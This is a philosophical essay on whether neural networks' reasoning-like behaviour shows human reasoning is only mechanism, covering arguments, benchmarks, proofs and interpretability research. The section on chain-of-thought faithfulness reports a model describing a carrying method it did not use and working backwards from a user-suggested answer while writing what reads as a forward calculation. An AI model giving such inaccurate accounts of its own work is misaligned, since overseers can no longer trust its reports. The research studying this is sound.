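# Does the success of neural networks at mimicking reasoning show that reasoning is nothing more than a mechanism?

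## The argument and the terms it uses

Reasoning is drawing conclusions from premises. Someone who knows that the last train leaves at eleven, and sees that it is ten past eleven, concludes that the train has gone. People have long treated fluent, sensible speech as the best outward sign of this ability. René Descartes wrote in the seventeenth century that a machine might well utter words, but could not arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". The survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) opens with this passage because large language models appear to do what Descartes ruled out.

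A large language model is a neural network, a computing system that learns from data and is loosely inspired by the brain. Its makers train it to predict the next piece of text, and usually then train it to answer questions and solve problems. Such models now write proofs, plans and arguments. These are examples of reasoning-like behaviour, which is output that would count as evidence of reasoning if a person produced it. The term leaves open whether any reasoning took place.

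Some people draw a conclusion about themselves from the success of neural networks. They reason that the machine only works out which word comes next, yet argues as well as a person does, so perhaps a person who argues is doing nothing more than that either. The historian Yuval Noah Harari came close to this inference at Davos in January 2026. He said that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people, according to The Christian Post's *Historian warns AI will take over religion, law*. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva reports that he also turned to human thinking, asking his listeners to catch the next word that came into their heads and say whether they knew where it had come from.

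### Two arguments

Remarks like these run together two arguments that depend on different premises. The identity argument has five steps:

1. A neural network produces reasoning-like behaviour.
2. It does so by mechanism alone, that is, through parts and steps such as the network's weights and the computation that runs on them.
3. What the network does is reasoning.
4. People produce the behaviour by the same kind of process.
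5. So human reasoning is nothing more than that mechanism.

The first two steps together make up the sufficiency claim, that some mechanism is enough to produce reasoning-like behaviour. Few people now dispute it. Even Menuge (2025), a philosopher who believes in an immaterial soul, grants in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* that language models generate output that an unaided human would need intelligence to produce. The fourth step, the same-process claim, is about people, so no amount of engineering success can establish it without some evidence about people. The conclusion also contains the words "nothing more than", which appear in none of the premises.

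The dispensability argument is shorter:

1. Reasoning-like behaviour was the ground for believing that people have a capacity of reason.
2. An explanation that mentions no such capacity can account for the behaviour.
3. So the ground for believing in the capacity is gone.

The view that reasoning is only a mechanism has a long history. Thomas Hobbes held in the seventeenth century that reasoning is only "reckoning", or computation, which on Menuge's account made an immaterial soul redundant. The first premise also has some history behind it. *Language and Thought* (2025) says that thinkers as far apart as Descartes and Alan Turing, the mathematician who proposed conversation as a test for machine intelligence, treated facility with language as a critical mark of reasoning. This does not show that language was ever the *only* ground, as the argument requires.

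The identity argument and the dispensability argument are hard to combine. The first works only if the network is reasoning, since otherwise its workings would reveal nothing about what reasoning is, while the second works only if the network's behaviour comes about without reason. A person who uses both could avoid the conflict by saying that the network lacks only a *separate* faculty of reason, something over and above its mechanism. But then the dispensability argument counts only against that faculty, and not against the capacity to reason, where a capacity is what a system is able to do, whatever the means. Hobbes, for example, wanted to get rid of the soul but never doubted that people can draw conclusions from premises.

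### How a network produces an answer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Language models add an operation called attention, which updates the numbers that represent one word using those of other relevant words. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the model to connect "it" with "class".

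Training sets the model's weights automatically. In the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability, P(tokenₙ | token₁, …, tokenₙ₋₁), to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "be" 90 per cent, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gave "be" 10 per cent, the penalty is about 2.3. An optimisation procedure shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the penalty, and repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. To write something, the trained model generates a likely next token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

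Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and adjust it towards responses that human raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the results in place of the raters. The model attempts a problem many times, the checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the text that led to right answers more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid some common pitfalls of training on human feedback. Models trained this way write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use a result from line three on line ten and solve multi-step problems that it cannot solve in a single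 pass through the network.

The everyday version of the inference relies heavily on the phrase "it only predicts the next word", which is a poor description. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating the training objective as a full account of what the trained system does. The objective shaped the system, but we can't tell from the objective alone what computation the system ended up with, and the later stages of training have other objectives. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the point with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Alexander adds that, on one influential theory, brains learn by predicting what the senses will deliver next, so at the level where a model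 is "just" a predictor, a person is one as well. This makes people and machines more alike, but it is much less dismissive of either than it sounds, because if prediction can build a system that does real arithmetic, people can be predictors and still do real arithmetic.

### What is computed, how, and in what

The vision neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three questions about any system that processes information. His example was a supermarket cash register, which adds numbers.

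The most abstract question about a system is what it computes and why it computes that. Addition, for example, maps two numbers to a third, such as 27 and 15 to 42. The order of the two numbers doesn't affect the result, and adding zero changes nothing. These properties explain why a shop uses addition rather than another operation, since a bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods.

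The algorithm comes next, together with the way the system writes its numbers down. To add 27 and 15, a child with a pencil adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and gets 42. A computer may hold the same numbers in binary, as 11011 and 1111, and get 101010, which is 42. Another person starts at 27 and counts on fifteen.

The last question is about the material. The child's column method would be the same whether it ran in a brain or in the gears of an adding machine.

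Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, which makes them useful here. Correct answers, however many, show that a system computes addition, but they do not show whether it carries or counts. Mistakes are more informative. If the correct answer is 42, a child who forgets to carry gets 32, while one who loses count is more likely to get 41 or 43. Some behaviour, such as these mistakes, can therefore be evidence about which algorithm a system uses, but a high score is not.

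The same-process claim is mostly about the algorithm, since few people would care if brains and neural networks differed only in what they are made of. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) is a reply by two language researchers to 25 commentaries on their work, and one of the main disputes in it is about this claim. Several critics object that a match between what models and people compute does not justify conclusions about how people compute it. Futrell and Mahowald accept that anyone making such comparisons must say which level they mean. But unlike the critics, they expect that systems facing the same hard problem will often converge on similar internal solutions, as neural networks and the visual system seem to have done. That is a reason to look inside both models and people, and the expectation may prove right, but it is still uncertain.

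### The machine question and the human question

"Do these machines reason?" and "What is human reasoning?" are separate questions, although public argument tends to treat them as one.

Researchers disagree about whether language models reason. *Language and Thought* finds that they do by a modest standard, which requires reasonably good inferences across many domains by something beyond memorisation. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also concludes that they reason, but says that what they do is only a part of what people do when they reason. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) concludes that they don't, arguing that their output resembles reasoning because they learned from human explanations, and that the underlying process is purely statistical. Some of this disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Millière and Buckner point out that some philosophers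 count a step in thought as reasoning only if the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion, while others require only that the step follow the structure of the information and not its particular subject matter. A network might well meet the second, looser standard without meeting the first.

Even if the answer is yes, that settles little about people. Futrell and Mahowald discuss an example from the linguist Philip Resnik that shows why. Sharks locate prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. A shark's hunting is real, but a biologist who understood it completely would not thereby know how a dolphin hunts. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin researchers would still learn a great deal from a shark, for instance about what catching prey requires and which of their assumptions about it were wrong. That seems right, but the researchers would have to examine a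 dolphin to find out which lessons carried over.

If networks only match patterns, and matching patterns is not reasoning, it does not follow that people do anything more, so the question of whether human reasoning is only a mechanism stays just as open. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday cause-and-effect problems to people and to 46 language models, found similar errors in both, and concluded that both rely heavily on pattern-matching. Evidence about how people reason has to come from testing people, as theirs did.

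### Three conclusions

People who are impressed by neural networks draw conclusions of very different strength, often within a single paragraph.

The mildest claim is that a mechanism can be enough to produce the behaviour. *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Bengio and Conitzer, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue showed that an efficient search through a vast number of possible continuations is enough for superhuman chess. It did not show that grandmasters play that way, and they cannot, because no human being can search so many positions. Bengio and Conitzer argue that language models show something similar about fluent language, which in principle requires nothing more complex than the techniques these models use. This refutes Descartes's claim that no machine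 could produce such language, and with it any argument for an immaterial mind that rested on the behaviour alone. Bengio and Conitzer go a little further and suggest that much more of human speech, and even of the thought behind it, runs on autopilot than people like to believe. They support this with ordinary experiences, such as talking without effort on a familiar topic, and acknowledge that they do not know how deep this goes.

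A stronger conclusion, which philosophers call reduction, is that human reasoning *is* such a mechanism. Reasoning would still exist, just as the heat of a gas exists even though it is the motion of the gas's molecules. Reduction requires both the sufficiency claim and the same-process claim.

The most drastic conclusion, called elimination, is that reason does not exist and there is only the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* describes the general view as the claim that some or all of the mental states people ordinarily believe in do not exist. In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if a certain kind of neural network were the right model of human memory, there would be no beliefs. Elimination takes more away than reduction does, and the two are incompatible, since a thing that does not exist cannot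 be identical with a mechanism. The dispensability argument does not establish elimination on its own. If a fox turns out to have made the noise in the garden, the noise is no longer evidence of a burglar, but that doesn't prove there was no burglar.

Most people who draw the inference today stop at something like reduction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says in R&D World that people understand language "in much the same way as these large language models". The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not*, calls human thought "likely fundamentally autoregressive", meaning that it generates each step from the steps before it. Researchers at Brown University are more guarded. In The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026), the psychologist Roman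 Feiman says nobody can ignore the match in behaviour, and his colleague Ellie Pavlick asks whether humans are "just really big information processors".

Most critics of the argument object to the same-process claim. In *LLMorphism* (2026), the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro coins that word for the belief that human thought works like a language model. He classes the belief as a bias, though he has no direct evidence yet of how many people hold it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to the same-process claim about one model, Centaur, which predicts human behaviour very well. It argues that human-like output, even with some correlation with brain activity, does not establish that the model works as people do. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* goes further and holds that models often match human responses for reasons that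 bear no resemblance to human ones. Menuge objects to an earlier claim, that the network is reasoning at all. He argues that a model may pick up a valid rule of logic from its training text but has no insight into why the rule is valid, and would have picked up a fallacy just as readily from worse text.

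## What neural networks now do and how they do it

By late 2026, models could clearly do more than reproduce what people had already written, so Menuge's point about training text matters less than it otherwise would. The best evidence of this ability comes from mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers whose zeros determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. Few people expected a proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

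Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked it in about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of a shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, checked the steps. So the proof is correct. The checks don't show how anyone found it, because a checker accepts any valid proof, whether it came from insight or luck.

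Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work over months, and doubts that current AI could have done it without him. This affects the second step of the identity argument, that the network produces the behaviour by mechanism alone, because some of the reasoning was Alpöge's. Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, supports Marcus about the early stages. Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, but he writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

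He gives one example. An older proof of a simpler relative of the hypothesis depends on functions that vanish several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge and Claude looked at imitating the effect with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of √X links for a sum of length X, so a thousand links for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

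Cases with less human help followed within days. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. A two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For an n-by-n table both have an enormous number of terms, but the determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of n. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, except in number systems where adding and subtracting are the same. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, according to Anthropic's version, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power nᵏ,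 because nᵏ equals exp(k log n).

According to a newspaper report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Anthropic says that an internal research version of Claude found the company's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. A version of this problem had been open for decades. The three researchers who published the algorithm credit the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model and describe their own part as checking and simplifying. The sufficiency claim no longer needs the Riemann proof, because results like these show that a mechanism is enough to produce reasoning-like behaviour of the highest standard, at least in mathematics.

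### Why stored text does not explain the proofs

A few years ago there was good reason to suspect that models were copying. *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, collects several examples. On one set of programming challenges, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems published before its training data ended and none of ten published afterwards. In another experiment, researchers asked GPT-4 what short programs would print, both in the programming language Python, which numbers the items in a list from zero, and in an imaginary version that numbers them from one. A human programmer could adapt to the change easily, but GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply. The model evidently relied in part on having seen a great deal of ordinary Python.

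An open problem is the extreme form of such a test, because there is no text containing the answer for a model to have stored. Matrix multiplication, the standard way of combining two tables of numbers, is an even stronger example. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n tables, and since the late 1960s researchers had tried to find how low the exponent could go. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the limit is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that over the decades colleagues had often told him with extreme confidence that it was 2, so a model that only repeated expert opinion would have got this wrong.

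A model could still reuse known techniques in a new proof. Aaronson's first impression is that both VP ≠ VNP proofs finish with diagonalisation, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Any model's training data will include many examples of this technique. He calls an earlier step in the proofs highly nontrivial, and Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher whom 张 quotes, judges that the advance goes far beyond previous techniques. Human mathematicians also build new proofs from old techniques, so the familiar parts of a proof don't show that it was produced without reasoning. The results rule out a store of finished answers, but not a mechanism that recombines learned patterns, as long as it can recombine them into long, new and correct arguments.

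### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Skill in mathematics might not carry over well to other tasks. Williams raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Tests in other areas give some idea of how well it does.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The difference suggests that results depend partly on the software around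 a network and not only on its weights. That software is also a mechanism, so this doesn't undermine the sufficiency claim.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, looked for easy questions that models get wrong. One question is how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant of a question correctly on every try, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent.

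Random errors alone would cause some such drop. A model that errs at random on 3 per cent of its attempts will get four in a row right about 89 per cent of the time, since 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89. It is more telling that all five models, given four tries, succeeded in every group of questions, so they had the capacity but did not use it reliably. A rule wired into a pocket calculator, by contrast, works every time or fails in the same way every time.

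The remaining failures are limited evidence of poor reasoning. The exam includes only questions that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so it concentrates on weak spots. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts the mugs may have misread the picture but reasoned well from what it took the picture to contain.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

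The best-known experimental case against reasoning in these models is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). The team distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because the questions might have been in the models' training data. They noticed that people had done better on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 one, while models had done worse, which would make sense if the older questions had leaked into the training data. The team therefore used puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust while keeping the rules the same.

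One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 and ten need 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying people across a river with restrictions on who may be left together. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each level of difficulty and gave Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

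Models that wrote no chain of thought did as well as or better than those that did on the easiest puzzles, but the chain of thought helped on harder ones. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near that point, the chains of thought became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

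Critics soon found weaknesses in the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. The river crossing is impossible with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so a model that failed it had not made a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi is always solvable, but writing out every move is a severe test of accuracy. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary trial in which several models instead wrote a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list has at least 32,767 moves. This is limited evidence of reasoning, because the program is a textbook exercise that the models had surely seen before.

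*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a better explanation of the collapse. Suppose a model has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each move right and its errors are independent. It will complete an eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 77 per cent of the time, a ten-disk puzzle 36 per cent of the time, and a twelve-disk puzzle less than 2 per cent of the time. A tiny, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of understanding. The paper reports a test of a more refined version of this idea on ten disks, with labels shuffled at random so that memorised solutions would be useless. Accuracy collapsed, as Apple had found, and the curve fitted the error model.

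That accounts for the falling accuracy, but it does not obviously explain why the models wrote less just as the puzzles became harder. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also found that models still had trouble at around eight disks when the researchers broke the task into smaller stages, so the length of the answer can't have been the only cause, and Apple's finding partly stands for those models.

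The Apple results may not apply to current models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls them wrong, attributes them to a quirk in how companies trained models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gave no figures, and he works for the company that makes those models. Still, it would be surprising if models that can produce Lean-checked proofs broke down on a 255-move puzzle, and the collapse seen in 2025 doesn't establish how the models of late 2026 perform.

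### Right answers from the wrong rule

Accuracy can also make a model seem better at reasoning than it is. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, used 480 puzzles made of coloured grids and built around simple concepts such as "inside" or "on top of". Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, to see whether a model had found the intended concept.

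When the grids came as text, the best models matched people's accuracy. But the models' stated rules captured the intended concept far less often than people's did, and often relied on "surface-level" shortcuts, in the study's terms. In an invented case, the rule is to keep the top object, which happens to be red in every example. A solver that keeps the red object will get the right answer until the top object is blue.

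With images, by contrast, accuracy dropped sharply, but the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. A score can therefore overrate or underrate a model's grasp of a concept. The study depends on treating a stated rule as the rule the model used, but there is a good deal of evidence that models' descriptions of their own work are unreliable.

### Whether the chain of thought is the process

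Three lines of research suggest that a model's chain of thought is often not a transcript of its reasoning. It looks like one because it sets out a plan, works through cases and sometimes goes back to correct a mistake, but reading it may not show how the model reasons.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small language models on tasks such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. On the harder versions, models that had to answer at once did poorly, but models that first printed a row of dots could solve them. Extra tokens can therefore help even when they contain no information about the problem, because each one gives the network another position at which to compute before it answers. The researchers had to train the models specially to use the dots, and the result shows that this is possible, not that commercial models normally do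 it.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models to find paths through mazes, with the steps of a standard search method as the chain of thought. Models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave a correct path. The group then trained models on steps that had nothing to do with the maze. Quanta Magazine reports that this did not degrade performance. People taught long division from examples with the wrong working would presumably do worse than people taught with the right working.

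These were small models with narrow training, but a 2025 study by Weiyan Shi and colleagues at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, looked at leading models whose weights are public. According to Quanta Magazine, between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps in their chains of thought had minimal causal impact on the answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. The other steps did have some effect, so the chain of thought in these models contributes to the answer but isn't a faithful record of how the model reached it. A reader can't tell by looking which steps mattered.

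The strongest models are harder to study in this way because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry. Bubeck told Quanta that anyone could look at its chain of thought and that it reasons "like a human would". But OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts rewrote with the help of another model.

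Kambhampati proposes that "approximate retrieval" explains all this. On his view, a model assembles a plausible solution from the vast number of worked examples it has absorbed, rather than looking up a stored answer or working through an algorithm. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. The chain of thought then helps somewhat as muttering helps a person trying to remember a name. The words needn't form an argument, provided they make the right continuation more likely. The hypothesis would explain why dots and irrelevant steps can work, and why models improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where training can rely on automatic checking.

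It is less clear what the hypothesis rules out. Kambhampati ties it to an "inference horizon", a limit, set by training, on how many steps a model can follow. He thinks that Apple's puzzles exposed this limit and that newer models have extended it. But if training can extend the horizon far enough to settle VP ≠ VNP, "retrieval" has to include producing a long argument that nobody had written, and then it differs little from reasoning. Kambhampati considers the question open. He also observes that many AI systems work well because ordinary software guides them and checks their output. In such a system, some of the network's apparent good judgement comes from the checker discarding bad attempts.

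### Two calculations inside a model

Because a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable, researchers have started to study the computation directly. The most detailed work of this kind is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second, more readable network to reproduce the effects of part of the original. Its components, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas or numbers that end in 6. The researchers could then draw a diagram of which features activated which others as the model answered a given prompt. The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing or adding a feature in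 the original and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

One prompt asked the model to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The right answer is Austin. A model could have stored a direct association between Dallas, capital and Austin. Alternatively it could take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The diagram showed the two-step route:

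1. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the capital features together activated features for saying "Austin".

The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered Sacramento. If it had only linked Dallas to Austin, the swap should have made no difference. The answer therefore depended on the intermediate step, even though the model never wrote the word "Texas". The model also had a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so it was using association and inference at once.

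This is a very small inference, but it counts against the idea that a next-token predictor cannot contain anything corresponding to a step of reasoning. Like an intermediate conclusion, the Texas features followed from one piece of information and combined with another to give a result.

The other prompt was 36 + 59. The model did not carry a 1, as a schoolchild would. It worked along two routes at the same time:

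1. One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" fed into features for a total somewhere near 92.
2. The other route handled only the last digits. One feature responded to the combination of a number that ends in 6 and a number that ends in 9, and it activated a feature for totals that end in 5.
3. The two results then met. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gave.

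The last-digit route works like the small table children memorise for sums below twenty. The model also used the same entry in tasks that did not ask for a sum, such as predicting the year of a journal article from its volume number. It had therefore stored a reusable piece of arithmetic and not just the fact that 36 + 59 = 95. It calculated the answer partly from things it had memorised, so its method is hard to classify as either memorisation or calculation alone.

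When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. It had not calculated the sum that way. The model probably acquired the two abilities separately. It learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, and to do sums through whatever adjustments to its weights improved its predictions. Nothing in that training compared the explanation with the calculation.

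Lindsey and colleagues found the same mismatch in a chain of thought. They gave the model a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate, and mentioned that their own answer was 4. The model wrote down a value for the cosine that would lead to 4. The diagram showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, although the text read like a forward calculation. On an easier problem, where the model could do the necessary step, the written working was similar in style but did match the computation.

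The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The readable network reproduces the original imperfectly, and the diagrams don't explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to. Nobody has traced a research-level proof in this way, so it is unknown how a model gets from a two-step inference about Texas to the theta lifts in the Riemann proof.

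Even so, the work supports the second step of the identity argument more directly than any test score could. In the cases researchers have traced, they could follow the answer from the input through identifiable parts of the network, and change it by changing those parts. The sum also illustrates Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it does so. An observer who relied on the model's own description of its method would have been wrong about the algorithm.

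### A proof that learning human-level cognition is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue on mathematical grounds that no practical amount of learning from data can produce a system with human-like or human-level cognition. They call any system that appears to have it a "decoy" at best, and argue that people who treat such systems as models of themselves end up with an impoverished picture of their own minds. If they are right, the identity argument fails without any need to compare a network with a brain.

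In the proof, an engineer works in ideal conditions and can draw as many error-free samples of how people behave in different situations as time permits. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves as a person might. The standard is very low, since the program only has to pick a human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance would.

Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this to a problem that complexity theorists already knew to be hard. Someone receives samples of data and is promised that either some short program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does better than chance. The task is to tell which. A fast learning method for the engineer's task, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, would solve this problem quickly too. One could run the method on the samples and test the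 program it returned on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, the data would be predictable, and otherwise they would not. Since nobody believes that the hard problem has a fast solution, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no fast learning method.

The argument by van Rooij and colleagues assumes that no fast algorithm, even one that uses random choices, can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture P ≠ NP, which is unproved. Most experts accept P ≠ NP, and few critics of the argument would want to rely on its being false. Aaronson puts his confidence in it at 96 per cent. He lowered his estimate from 97 to 95 after AI systems refuted a related conjecture about how slow such problems must be to solve, and raised it by a point after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

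The more vulnerable assumption concerns the data, an objection Michael Guerzhoy makes in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The hardness result covers every possible kind of data, including data whose pattern is almost impossible to find, whereas human behaviour is one particular kind. Similarly, a code that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet is easy to break, even though no fast method can break every possible code. To apply the theorem to people, one would have to show that their behaviour is among the hard cases, which the proof assumes. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for real learning systems favouring some patterns over others. A system that favours the patterns found in human behaviour could learn it quickly and still fail on most other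 data.

A defender of the theorem can fairly reply that nobody has identified what structure in human behaviour makes it easy to learn. Until someone does, there is no guarantee that more data and bigger networks will fully reproduce that behaviour, and the theorem is a useful warning against assuming one.

The present performance of neural networks casts doubt on how van Rooij and colleagues apply the theorem, though not on the theorem itself, because success on some data can't refute a mathematical result about all possible data. Writing is a kind of human behaviour, and language models predict what people write next far better than chance. If human behaviour were as hard to learn as the theorem's worst cases, even this should have been impractical. So at least a large part of human behaviour seems to be learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that they mean cognition across every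 situation a person might face, and that the models' remaining errors on easy questions show how far off that is. But their claim is then a much weaker objection to the identity argument, which is only about reasoning, and perhaps needs only some central cases of it.

The theorem also does not support the view that human reasoning is more than a mechanism. Van Rooij and colleagues treat cognition as a form of computation, and want to use computer models to develop and test theories of it. Their result is about how hard it would be to find the right program by learning from examples of behaviour, and it would hold even if all human thought consisted of running such a program.

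## Whether a model of reasoning is itself reasoning

The third step of the identity argument is that what the network does is reasoning. An old objection is that a model of a thing is not the thing. A weather service's computer can model a storm without producing any rain, and in the same way a program might reproduce everything a person says in an argument without reasoning at all. The objection depends on the difference between a simulation, which represents how a thing behaves, and an instance, which is a case of the thing itself.

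### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), gives the best-known version of the objection. Searle was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program by Roger Schank's group at Yale could infer that the man had not eaten the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because the group had given it general information about restaurants. Some AI researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story and explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view strong AI. The second claim is close to the identity argument, since it moves from a program's success to a conclusion about people.

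Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room:

1. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is only a collection of shapes.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its shapes to those in the first.
3. He receives a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which shapes to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the shapes he hands back answers, and the English rules a program.
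5. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

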